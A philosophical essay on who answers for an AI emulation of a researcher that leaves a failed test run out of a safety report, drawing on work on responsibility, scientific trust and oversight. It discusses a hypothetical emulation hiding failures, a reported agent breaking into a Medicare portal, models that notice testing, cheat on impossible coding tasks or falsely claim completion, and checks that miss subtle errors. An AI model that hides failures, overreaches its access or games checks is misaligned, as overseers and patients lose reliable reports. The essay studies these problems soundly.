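Scientific journals already make answerability a condition of authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. In 2023, after several papers had named ChatGPT as a co-author, the committee added that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

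The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position that year. It added that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author because authorship carries accountability, and *Science* also refused. Under these rules, the human authors answer for every part of a paper, including anything an AI system wrote.

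Editors can enforce this principle by retracting a paper or asking the author's employer to investigate, and either can end a career. But they don't always apply it consistently. Journals sometimes list an author who died before publication. Like a chatbot, she cannot answer questions, so they rely on her surviving colleagues. Unlike a dead author, a faithful brain emulation could defend its paper, so the claim that AI cannot be responsible would be open to dispute in its case, though COPE's legal objection would still apply.

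Ana would not be an author of the emulation's report either under the ICMJE's conditions, since she did not work on it or approve it. Listing her as one would be guest authorship, which editors treat as misconduct. The manager might qualify if he had helped plan the assessment and revise the report. If he had only requested the assessment, nobody would qualify as an author, and a journal that followed the rules could not publish the report.

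### Too many people to ask

Kiener first defended a way to close the gap, but two years later argued in *AI and Responsibility* that the gap usually does not exist. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener calls this strict answerability because it does not require fault.

The main example is the blameless lorry driver who kills a child. According to the legal philosopher John Gardner, a reason remains when we fail to satisfy it. A father who could not take his children to the beach today has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. The driver took every precaution to protect people like this child, but the precautions failed. If he shrugged and drove away, he would be treating her death as if it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that he owes her parents an answer,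 even if it is only that he did his best and could not have stopped.

Shoemaker disagrees. The accident reflects no judgement of the driver's, so he has nothing to defend or revise and is not answerable in Shoemaker's sense. Shoemaker wants a defence of a judgement, whereas Kiener wants an acknowledgement, an account of the precautions, and an assurance that the driver takes the death seriously. The parents could reasonably want what Kiener describes even if they knew that the driver had no judgement to defend.

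Many people contribute to what an AI system does, and most of them have some duty to prevent harm. Kiener compares them with two assassins whose bullets kill only in combination. Each is answerable for the whole death, because responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. Making a smaller contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer, or mean that others should be asked first, but it does not remove that duty. Someone who only stood ready, such as an engineer who prepared a second emulation in case the first one crashed, would not be answerable for the patient's injury, even if the second emulation would also have dropped run 17.

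In the careful version of the case, the test gives these results.

| Candidate | Contribution to the harm | Duty to guard against it | Strictly answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Released the system | To release only systems that it has good reason to think safe | Yes |
| The manager | Gave the emulation the job and accepted the report | To make sure that the assessment is sound | Yes |
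| The builders | Produced an emulation that hid a failure when a release was close | To test it under the pressures it would meet | Yes |
| Ana, if she helped to build and test the emulation | Supplied her record and approved the copy | To report any flaws she noticed or should have noticed | Yes |
| Ana, if she knew nothing about the emulation | Wrote the reports that the builders used | None | No |

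The last two rows differ only because of Ana's duties. Her record contributed to the harm in both, but that isn't enough to make her answerable, since her parents and teachers also contributed and nobody would send the family to them.

Kiener thinks that so much responsibility creates a dilemma. Nobody can question everyone involved in a large AI system, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Kiener's solution is for some of them to volunteer, because someone who has agreed to answer cannot complain that the choice was arbitrary. The dilemma is less severe than it looks, at least for the laboratory, because Kiener allows that people may go first to those who bear more responsibility. Starting with the manager would then not be arbitrary.

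More seriously, the family could hear from all these people and still not get an answer to its question. Each could truthfully say that she had taken care, but none could defend the decision to put a release date ahead of a failed test, because none of them made it. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap requires a need for responsibility as well as a lack of it. Once there is a fair system for making people answer, it is unclear why we would also need someone to blame, unless the answers reveal a fault.

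That is persuasive for a role-played emulation, which has no will of its own, so the account leaves out no wrongdoer, but less so for a faithful brain emulation. If the copy knew it was risking patients' safety and hid the run anyway, it wronged them, and the manager's explanation cannot replace the copy's own. The laboratory would do better to let the family question the copy as well.

### A company answers for its agent

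In 2026 an AI company had to answer to a parliament for what one of its agents had done. The agent was an internal OpenAI system, not an emulation of a person. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. According to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

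OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. The company did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it meant to "take accountability" partly by helping Australia work out how developers and governments should handle such incidents. That may be useful, but it is not accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires a forum that can question the actor and pass judgement.

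OpenAI faced such a forum on 6 October, at a hearing in Sydney of the Australian parliament's committee on AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had seen the matter as technical and had wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he called this a mistake.

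Kwon also said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, but that it should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the break-in might never have come to light without the company's email. He said OpenAI would notify people at once in future, even before it fully understood what had happened. He added that it now monitored models in real time during tests and would welcome a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

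Nearly all of these answers concern people's decisions. In the press reports, Kwon says little about the agent's own conduct beyond calling the break-in accidental and not very sophisticated. The manager in Ana's laboratory would be in the same position.

The hearing also suggests a practical way round Kiener's dilemma. The committee questioned the company, so it did not have to track down every engineer who had worked on the agent. The company chose who would speak. This arrangement is convenient, but it also lets a company keep its most prominent leader from being questioned.

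ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator on 10 November. The regulator could penalise companies that break safety rules or do not report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. The review suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. The government plans to put its AI standards before parliament in 2027.

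However, the police had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation, and saw no need for further action at that stage. On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. By the start of December, OpenAI had supplied information and faced questions, but nobody had prosecuted it. Bovens would count the embarrassment of the hearing as a consequence. Anyone who wanted a penalty for the break-in would have to settle for a law that might punish future ones.

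### What did Ana agree to?

The agent in Australia was not based on a real person, so people had no original to blame. Ana is more exposed because her emulation bears her name. When some mock jurors could no longer blame an AI system, they blamed its users and victims instead, and people could shift blame to Ana in the same way.

Suppose Ana signed a form two years ago that let the laboratory train a model on her reports. Champagne and Tonkens compare accepting responsibility with medical consent, in which a patient takes on the risks of an operation and gives up the right to complain if one of them occurs. But the patient accepts risks only to herself. If she lets a student surgeon practise on her, she is not answerable for what the student does to the next patient. Similarly, Ana's consent may mean she cannot complain that the laboratory copied her, but it does not make her answerable to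 strangers for what the copy does.

Ana is answerable for having consented, much as someone who lends a car is answerable for lending it. A lender has little to explain if a sober friend with a good record crashes the car, but a great deal if she could see that he was drunk, though he is still the one who drove. Ana would have something to explain if she knew that the builders had used only her successful assessments, or that nobody would check the emulation's work. She would have much less to explain if she had agreed to an emulation that answers students' questions and the laboratory then gave it safety assessments, or if her employer had made it clear that she would lose her job by refusing.

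Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2024), who call such copies digital duplicates, propose several conditions for using one permissibly. One is that the person consents to its continuing use as well as its creation. This condition would also affect how far Ana is answerable. If she can withdraw the emulation but leaves it in use after learning that it drops failed runs before a release, she has made a new decision with full knowledge of the risk. If she cannot withdraw it, she can only warn people, and she should, since she may be the first to recognise the flaw.

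Ana commits herself to more if she lets the laboratory put "assessed by Ana" at the top of each report, because she then invites readers to rely on her, and they can fairly ask her to justify the invitation. But she could not check every report. If fifty instances each wrote twenty reports overnight, and she needed twenty minutes to read one, she would need more than eight working weeks to read them all. She could honestly tell readers that the emulation had agreed with her on 190 of 200 test records. She would then have to answer for that figure, but not for each of the thousand reports. If she reads a report and signs it, she answers for it as she would for a junior colleague's report that she had read and signed.

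The laboratory might ask her to sign a contract making her responsible for everything the emulation does. By Kiener's argument, she could take on a duty to explain and apologise, but she could not make herself blameworthy for a report she never saw. She would also be promising to answer for thousands of reports before they existed. The laboratory assigns the jobs, so it can limit the risk far more easily than she can.

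If Ana earns a fee for each report, the reasoning behind strict liability suggests she should share the cost of the harm. If she receives 2 percent of what the emulation earns and the patient's family wins $1 million, her share might be $20,000. She could owe this without having done anything wrong, just as shareholders can lose money over a fraud they knew nothing about. The fee would also give her a motive to overlook flaws, which is a good reason for someone else to test the emulation.

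Ana would find it harder to disown the emulation's failures if she had been taking credit for its successes. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,800 people in four countries to judge someone who had produced a text with a language model. Participants generally gave the user more credit for a good text if the model had been trained on the user's own earlier writing. That training made no reliable difference to how much they blamed the user for a harmful text, with a partial exception in China. But the user had at least decided to produce the text, whereas Ana had no part in the emulation's report.

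Ana may also be a victim. If the laboratory used her name without permission, the false report misrepresents her, which is one of the risks that Hurshman and colleagues list for digital duplicates. The laboratory then owes both her and the family an explanation. She may still feel something like the lorry driver's regret and want to speak to the family. That would be generous, but she should make sure the laboratory speaks to them too, because an apology from the human Ana would make a good story and could draw attention away from everyone else involved.

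### Is the omission evidence about Ana?

Ana's colleagues may not hold her answerable for the report but still wonder whether she would have done the same. How much they can learn about her from the emulation depends on how often a flaw in the copying would make an emulation of a scrupulous person leave out the run. Suppose they initially think there is a 10 percent chance that Ana tends to leave out failures when a release is close. The percentages below are invented, but they show how much the kind of emulation matters.

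| Kind of emulation | Chance it drops the run if Ana has the tendency | Chance it drops the run if she does not | Colleagues' estimate after the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | 60% | 2% | 77% |
| Trained emulation | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Role-played emulation | 30% | 30% | 10% |

If a faithful brain emulation of Ana left out the run, that would be a strong reason to suspect Ana. It would be a weak reason if the emulation were a trained one. If a model were only role-playing Ana, it would be no reason to suspect her, because the model would have left out the run whoever it was playing.

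The laboratory can estimate the third column. The builders could use the same method to make emulations of ten other researchers, with their consent, and give each emulation the same records and deadline. If eight of the ten drop run 17, the method is probably at fault. If only Ana's does, her colleagues have more reason to wonder about her. They could also compare her past reports with the raw records, which would be better evidence than anything an emulation did because she wrote those reports herself.

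Even an accurate emulation could mislead the engineers about how Ana behaves. People often cope with a weakness by avoiding situations that bring it out. Ana may know that she gets careless under pressure, and so ask a colleague to read a report before she finishes it, or refuse to finish one on the day of a release. The emulation worked through the night with nobody to ask. With enough time, the engineers could probably find a situation in which an emulation of almost anyone would hide a failure.

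The laboratory might reasonably ask a second person to read the reports Ana writes close to a deadline. But it should not take her off safety work or mark her record, because that would punish her for something she has not done. If the raw records show that she has reported every failed run for ten years, her colleagues have good reason to keep trusting her, whatever they decide about the emulation.

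## Does the lack of accountability weaken the case for delegating high-stakes work?

Suppose Ana's raw records are clean and her colleagues go on giving her safety assessments. They have never checked everything she did. Asked why they let her decide whether a system is safe, they might say that she is careful and honest, and add that if she ever hid a failure she would have to answer for it. They cannot add this about her emulation, which suggests an argument against giving it the work:

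1. A laboratory may give high-stakes work to a person it cannot fully check partly because it can hold her to account.
2. It cannot hold an emulation of her to account.
3. Nothing else about the emulation makes up for this.
4. So the laboratory has weaker grounds for giving the work to the emulation than for giving it to her.

The second premise is plausible for a role-played emulation but doubtful for a faithful brain emulation, which could explain itself and might have a reputation to lose. Even if the premise is true of all emulations, the conclusion still depends on the third premise, because climbers have excellent grounds for relying on a rope that nobody can hold to account. The conclusion is also only comparative, and weaker grounds may be good enough, especially if Ana has no time to do the work herself.

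### What accountability does for a laboratory

Accountability serves several functions, but the first premise treats it as a single thing. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that separates several ways accountability can be missing. When a machine causes harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame or nobody to pay for it. There may also be nobody with a duty to prevent the next harm, or nobody disposed to take responsibility for what machines do. One of these roles can go unfilled while the others are filled.

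Ana knows that hiding a failure could end her career, which gives her a reason to report failures even when her conscience is weak. Her colleagues don't think fear keeps her honest, and would trust her less if they did. But they could be wrong about her character, and the threat of dismissal helps protect them if they are. With an emulation, they lose that protection. They would need it less if they could measure how often the emulation hides failures, but otherwise nothing replaces it.

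Accountability also exposes mistakes, because people who expect to be questioned keep records and other people read them. Exposing mistakes depends more on the records and their readers than on the threat of punishment, and people who fear dismissal may even hide their mistakes. Engineers can log everything an emulation reads and writes, and can rerun its jobs.

Repairing harm hardly depends on Ana. If an injured patient wins $1 million, the laboratory or its insurer will have to pay, because Ana doesn't have $1 million. They could pay just as well if her emulation had written the report.

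The laboratory can exclude an unfit emulation from safety work, as it can exclude Ana, but it may do so too late. Ana writes about twenty reports a year, so if her colleagues took a month to discover a hidden failure, she would have written one or two more reports by then. Fifty instances of the emulation, each writing twenty reports a night, would have written 30,000 in the same month.

Finally, accountability lets the people a decision puts at risk get an answer from whoever made it. This function differs from the others because the patient's family can reasonably want an answer even if it won't prevent any future errors, and better tests cannot give them one.

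The first premise is therefore true, but a laboratory can get much of what accountability provides in other ways. The argument depends mainly on whether those ways work for the kind of judgement the laboratory wants from Ana.

### Why scientists need colleagues who can answer for their work

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, gives a reason to doubt that they do. Scientists divide their work, and often no member of a team could vouch for the whole result. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that they therefore have to trust one another. Colleagues don't have time to double-check everything, and they can't check work that requires expertise they lack. They trust each other not to invent data, do careless work or steal ideas.

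Colleagues also trust one another's value judgements. Suppose Ana has to decide whether a run that crashed after forty minutes counts as a failure. A strict rule will delay some safe systems, while a lenient one will let some dangerous ones through. Colleagues who accept her report also accept how she weighed those harms, although they did not see her do it.

Scientists support this trust by documenting their methods, reviewing one another's papers and training newcomers, and Koskinen holds that the trust would be unreasonable if they didn't. But they also have to trust the people who do the checking, because a peer review is useless if the reviewer didn't read the paper.

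Instruments fit into this arrangement as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who cannot explain how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it, and they can answer for it. Koskinen thinks that many AI systems do not fit because they are what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls essentially opaque: no human being could know everything relevant to how they reach their results. One of her examples is a small patch designed by Tom Brown and colleagues. When the patch is in a photograph, image classifiers label the photograph a toaster, whatever else it shows, and it is not entirely clear why. If even the developers cannot fully understand a classifier, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, and scientists can only rely on it blindly.

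She concludes that philosophers have no theory of trust that fits how scientists now work. She does not say that scientists should stop using AI. But a laboratory that relied on a trained emulation of Ana would have the problem she describes, because nobody could take informed responsibility for how the emulation weighs a false pass against a needless delay.

Nobody fully understands how Ana's brain works either. Koskinen answers that scientists accept a claim because of a public justification that others can examine, not because of what went on in somebody's head. This is a good answer, but it also supports relying on the emulation wherever others can check its reasons, as they can with a drifting sensor. Opacity is a problem when the laboratory has to accept a judgement and nobody can explain the reasons for it.

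### Can tests replace understanding?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that people can take full responsibility for a system they don't fully understand, as long as they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable. Parents, for example, are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old does, though his brain is more complicated than any AI system and they often have no idea why he did it. Peters also worries that if responsibility required full understanding, AI companies could escape it by pointing out that nobody understands their products.

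The worry is justified, but the example shows only that parents can be made to pay, not that they would be wise to let the child write a safety assessment. The condition about monitoring and control is more useful to a laboratory, if its engineers could notice a bad assessment and correct it in time. Peters's *Living with Uncertainty*, a further reply to Koskinen from the same year, suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system's results may be too demanding.

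Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2, an opaque system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on such a system if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and shown that it is reliable. On this view, scientists still need to trust the people who tested it. AlphaFold2 is a favourable case because biologists can compare its predictions with shapes they have measured. Nobody has a similar set of correct answers for the odd results on which the laboratory most wants Ana's judgement.

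Duede (2022) argues that past success cannot by itself justify relying on a deep learning model, whether the success belongs to that model or to deep learning in general. This seems too strict for routine work, but it is a fair warning about odd results.

Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust* that scientists do not need to trust even one another. In his terms, trusting a colleague's report means assuming that she has good reasons for it, while relying on it means assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Ty Cobb, who has the best career batting average in baseball, got a hit in fewer than four of every ten official attempts, so his manager could not assume that he would get one but still had good reason to put him in the team.

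Machery also describes a senior scientist who learned that a junior colleague, "John", had invented the exciting data she had been presenting to others. She had stopped looking at the original data after his first results. Machery advises someone in her position to keep working with colleagues but to rely on them only where there are genuine signs of their competence and intentions. John had a career to lose and invented the data anyway, so the threat of disgrace doesn't always deter people, though we can't tell from this case how many others it did deter.

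Machery's kind of reliance is too weak for a safety assessment. A baseball manager can put up with a hitter who usually misses, because there will be another game tomorrow. A laboratory about to release a dangerous system needs to know how likely the report is to be right, and it can't work that out just from knowing that the emulation is able to do the work and tries to. It is also unclear what would count as evidence that a role-played emulation is trying to do anything.

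### Predictability and correction in place of blame

Another reply, written with automated alignment research in mind, accepts Koskinen's view that people need trust when they depend on work they cannot see into, but argues that an AI system can earn this trust without being a moral agent. It can do so by using discretion well, which means applying general rules sensibly to unforeseen cases. The system must be able to handle such cases, and do so stably and predictably, and people must be able to find and correct its mistakes without the system resisting.

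For Ana's emulation, the rule might be "report every failure", and the unforeseen case might be the run that crashed after forty minutes. If the emulation always reports crashed runs separately, explains why, and changes its practice when the engineers ask, they can plan around what it will do whether or not they can resent it.

This reply covers several of accountability's functions, since a laboratory that can find and correct errors can expose mistakes and remove an emulation that keeps making them. But predictability alone is worth little. An emulation that drops a failed run whenever a release is close is dangerous to people who don't know it does this, even though its behavior is predictable. The engineers have to know what an emulation will do in unusual cases, for which they have the fewest examples.

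Correction also requires someone to notice the error. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a test may not reveal the error that matters. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Those who propose correctability as a ground for trust concede that it fails when a model has this kind of awareness.

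Predictability and correctability are therefore good conditions for relying on an emulation, but a laboratory has to meet them first, and it may not be able to tell whether it has. They also do nothing for the patient's family unless some person is responsible for making the corrections.

### Are there choices that nobody should have to answer for?

Danaher argues that a lack of accountability is sometimes a benefit, because it can spare people blame for choices that have no good outcome. He calls a choice tragic when obligations conflict and every option leaves something morally important unsatisfied. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she failed the other.

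Danaher takes an explanation of this from Bernard Williams, that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. If you think you were married on a Friday and then discover that the date was a Saturday, nothing remains of the first belief. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and choose Aruba, you may still regret missing New York. Similarly, making the right moral choice does not cancel the obligation you left unmet.

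People cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that nothing was lost, by accepting responsibility and living with the regret, or by handing the choice to someone else. Handing it over often just moves the distress to that person. Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to, and some of them suffer for it. Danaher argues that a machine could take over a tragic choice without suffering, but that people will get the full benefit only if they don't look for a human to blame afterwards.

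He restricts the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable. He also wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it, because a company could use the label to escape blame for an ordinary failure. An insurance fund could compensate anyone who suffered unexpected harm.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a choice does not reduce anyone's responsibility for it. Hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is not. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field do well to ask an arbitrator, even if the arbitrator then divides it unfairly. But both farmers agreed to the arbitrator, and both have to live with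 the result. The hospital's patients did not choose Ana's emulation, so the laboratory cannot use the same defence against them.

Danaher's argument also does not apply to the missing run. A close deadline does not compete seriously with the obligation to tell the truth in a safety report, so leaving the run out was not a tragic choice. The decision to release the system could be tragic. If the system would save some patients this month but its fault would injure others, people would be harmed whatever the laboratory decided. If Danaher is right, the laboratory might have a reason to delegate that decision, but not the report that informs it. It instead delegated the report and kept the decision. A brain emulation would also be unsuitable for making tragic choices, because it might feel as bad about them as Ana would, and Danaher does not extend his argument to machines that can suffer.

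### More wrongdoing but better checks

A laboratory that gives up sanctions can try to compensate with better checks. The invented figures below illustrate what that would take. A wilful error here means deliberately hiding a failure, and a check catches the error if it finds the failure before the release.

| | Human researcher, open to sanction | Emulation, not open to sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful errors | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
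| Share that checks catch | 50% | 95% |
| Wilful errors in a million tasks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 50 | 950 |
| Undetected | 50 | 50 |
| Rate of undetected errors | 1 in 20,000 tasks | 1 in 20,000 tasks |

The emulation hides failures ten times as often as the human, but the checks on it miss only 5 percent of them, compared with 50 percent for hers. Undetected wilful errors are therefore equally common with either, so they give the laboratory no reason to prefer the human, even though it can punish her and can't punish the emulation. The third premise would be false in this case.

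The laboratory can plausibly check an emulation more thoroughly than a person, because it can rerun the emulation's jobs and check every report without insulting anyone. But some of these checks would work on people too. If the laboratory caught 95 percent of the human's wilful errors, only one in 200,000 of her tasks would contain an undetected one. Sanctions therefore still help wherever the laboratory can check the human and the emulation equally well.

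The result is sensitive to the share of the emulation's wilful errors that the checks catch. If they catch 90 percent instead of 95, the number of undetected errors doubles. The engineers could estimate this share by hiding failures in some reports and seeing how many the checks find. If the checks found 190 of 200 hidden failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 91 to 97 percent, which would mean one undetected error in every 11,000 to 33,000 tasks. This estimate also assumes that the emulation hides failures in the ways the engineers thought of.

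At the same error rate per task, whoever does more tasks makes more errors per year. At one in 20,000, a researcher who writes twenty reports a year would let through one undetected wilful error every thousand years on average. Fifty instances that together write a thousand reports a night would let one through every twenty nights on average. The total would stay the same if the instances only replaced reports that people would have written anyway, but a laboratory that can get a thousand reports a night will probably use more than people would have written.

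### When the checks miss what matters

The comparison depends on checks that catch 95 percent of the errors. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain why a laboratory might not have such checks. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to judge whether the next is safe. They argue that honest mistakes could make the plan fail disastrously, even if no agent deliberately sabotages it.

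The trouble comes from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear standard of success. Some are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people systematically misjudge the results. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted without evidence that light travels through a substance called the ether. In alignment research, someone has to judge what an honesty test shows about how a model will behave when it can do serious harm, because nobody can safely test it in that position.

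Training can make such errors harder to find. If developers reward agents for work that human reviewers approve of, training will tend to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Suppose 940 of the emulation's 1,000 errors are obvious, and the checks catch all of them. The other 60 are subtle, and the checks catch 10. That makes 950 caught and 50 missed, as in the table. Now suppose training removes every obvious error. The laboratory will catch 10 errors in the next million tasks, and may conclude that the emulation has become nearly a hundred times safer. But 50 errors still get through, as before, and the checks now catch only 17 percent of errors.

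Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a test for deceptive scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A faithful brain emulation of Ana may have an advantage here, because it should make the mistakes she makes, and her colleagues have years of practice at spotting those. A trained or role-played emulation could sound like Ana but make the mistakes of the underlying model. That would be worse than an agent that didn't sound like anyone in particular, because her colleagues would be looking for the wrong mistakes.

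The invented rate of one wilful error in 1,000 may also be too low for current systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Both companies have since released newer models, and impossible tasks elicit the worst behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often a system would falsify an ordinary report. But an emulation also faces an impossible task if it is pressed to pass an unsafe system and is not allowed to report a failure.

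### Errors that many instances share

Having several instances of the emulation check one another for subtle errors helps less if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the emulation makes a wilful error in one task in 1,000, and each of two checks catches 80 percent of these errors. If the second check is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the first one missed it, the two together catch 96 percent, leaving an undetected error in one task in 25,000. If both checkers are instances of the same emulation and miss exactly the same errors, together they still catch only 80 percent, leaving an undetected error in one task in 5,000.

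Shared errors can also mislead a laboratory when it combines evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each support the view that a new agent is not scheming. If each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how AI models work, and that assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be one in ten. A laboratory that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident in its overall assessment, even if the uncertainty given in each paper was correct.

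Human scientists also share assumptions, as physicists did when they believed in the ether, but fifty instances share their weights and training as well. The laboratory could ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers for people to examine closely. But the laboratory would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

Developers could try to train agents to do this kind of work well in two ways. They could train them on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can assess. Neither method is ready. With the first, developers can't confirm that the skill has carried over if they can't judge the results of the harder task. With the second, some of the smaller judgements will still be hard, and nobody has a satisfactory way to combine them when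 their errors are related.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Physicists gave up the ether after repeated experiments contradicted it, and the mistake did no serious harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks such safe opportunities to learn from its mistakes. If an assessment is too optimistic, the laboratory may find out only after releasing a dangerous system. A check that catches an error a week after the release should not count toward the table's 95 percent.

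The lack of sanctions also matters less when harm is irreversible, because sanctions on people are weaker in such cases too. Dismissing Ana would not repair a catastrophe, and no penalty would be proportionate to it. In the worst case, no court, laboratory or committee would be left to hold her to account. When the harm is bad enough, her colleagues' reasons for giving her the work have to come almost entirely from her character, her skill and their checks on her work before the release. This weakens the argument's first premise, and the gap between Ana and her emulation then depends on what the laboratory knows about each of them in advance.

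Some of the gap remains. Ana knows that her colleagues may find a hidden failure before the release and dismiss her for it, which can deter her even if nobody could punish her for the catastrophe itself. They can also question her before they decide, and she has her own reasons for not wanting a catastrophe. A faithful brain emulation would share those reasons, but her colleagues would have to find out whether a trained emulation did, and a single wrong judgment could lead to catastrophe.

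### What the laboratory owes the people it puts at risk

If the checks work as well as assumed in the table, a hospital patient faces the same chance of harm from an undetected wilful error whether Ana or the emulation wrote the safety report. The patient might still object to the emulation, because the laboratory has exposed her to a risk she did not choose and she can reasonably expect the people responsible to justify it to her. She could ask Ana why she had hidden a failure. If the emulation had hidden it, the patient could ask the manager why he used the emulation, but he couldn't tell her what justified leaving out the run.

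This loss affects fewer people than it first seems to. In a million tasks, the emulation makes 1,000 wilful errors, and the checks catch 950 of them before anyone is hurt. Nobody knows to ask about the other 50 while they stay hidden, just as nobody knows to ask about a person's undetected errors. The missing answer matters when a hidden error is discovered because someone has been injured. Those cases may be rare, but they are the ones in which people most want an answer.

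If the emulation let through half as many errors as the human, a patient who preferred the human would be accepting twice the risk to have someone to confront if something went wrong. Few people would want that for themselves, and nobody should choose it for other patients without asking them. If the risks were equal, though, patients would have a good reason to prefer the human. The laboratory would then need a better reason to use the emulation than its speed, because the laboratory benefits from the speed while the patients bear much of the risk.

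The laboratory can give part of the answer before any harm occurs by telling the hospital how often the emulation hid failures in testing, how many planted failures the checks missed, and who has the authority to stop a release. It should also explain how it weighed a false pass against a needless delay, since patients have a stake in that choice whoever makes it. Koskinen's point about value judgements applies here, because a patient may accept the laboratory's figures and still think it was too willing to risk her life. People at the laboratory can defend or change that policy even if nobody can get a satisfactory explanation from the emulation. If they can't state the error rate, or if nobody can check the work, they have no justification to give her, and they should not hand over the assessment because someone will apologise later.
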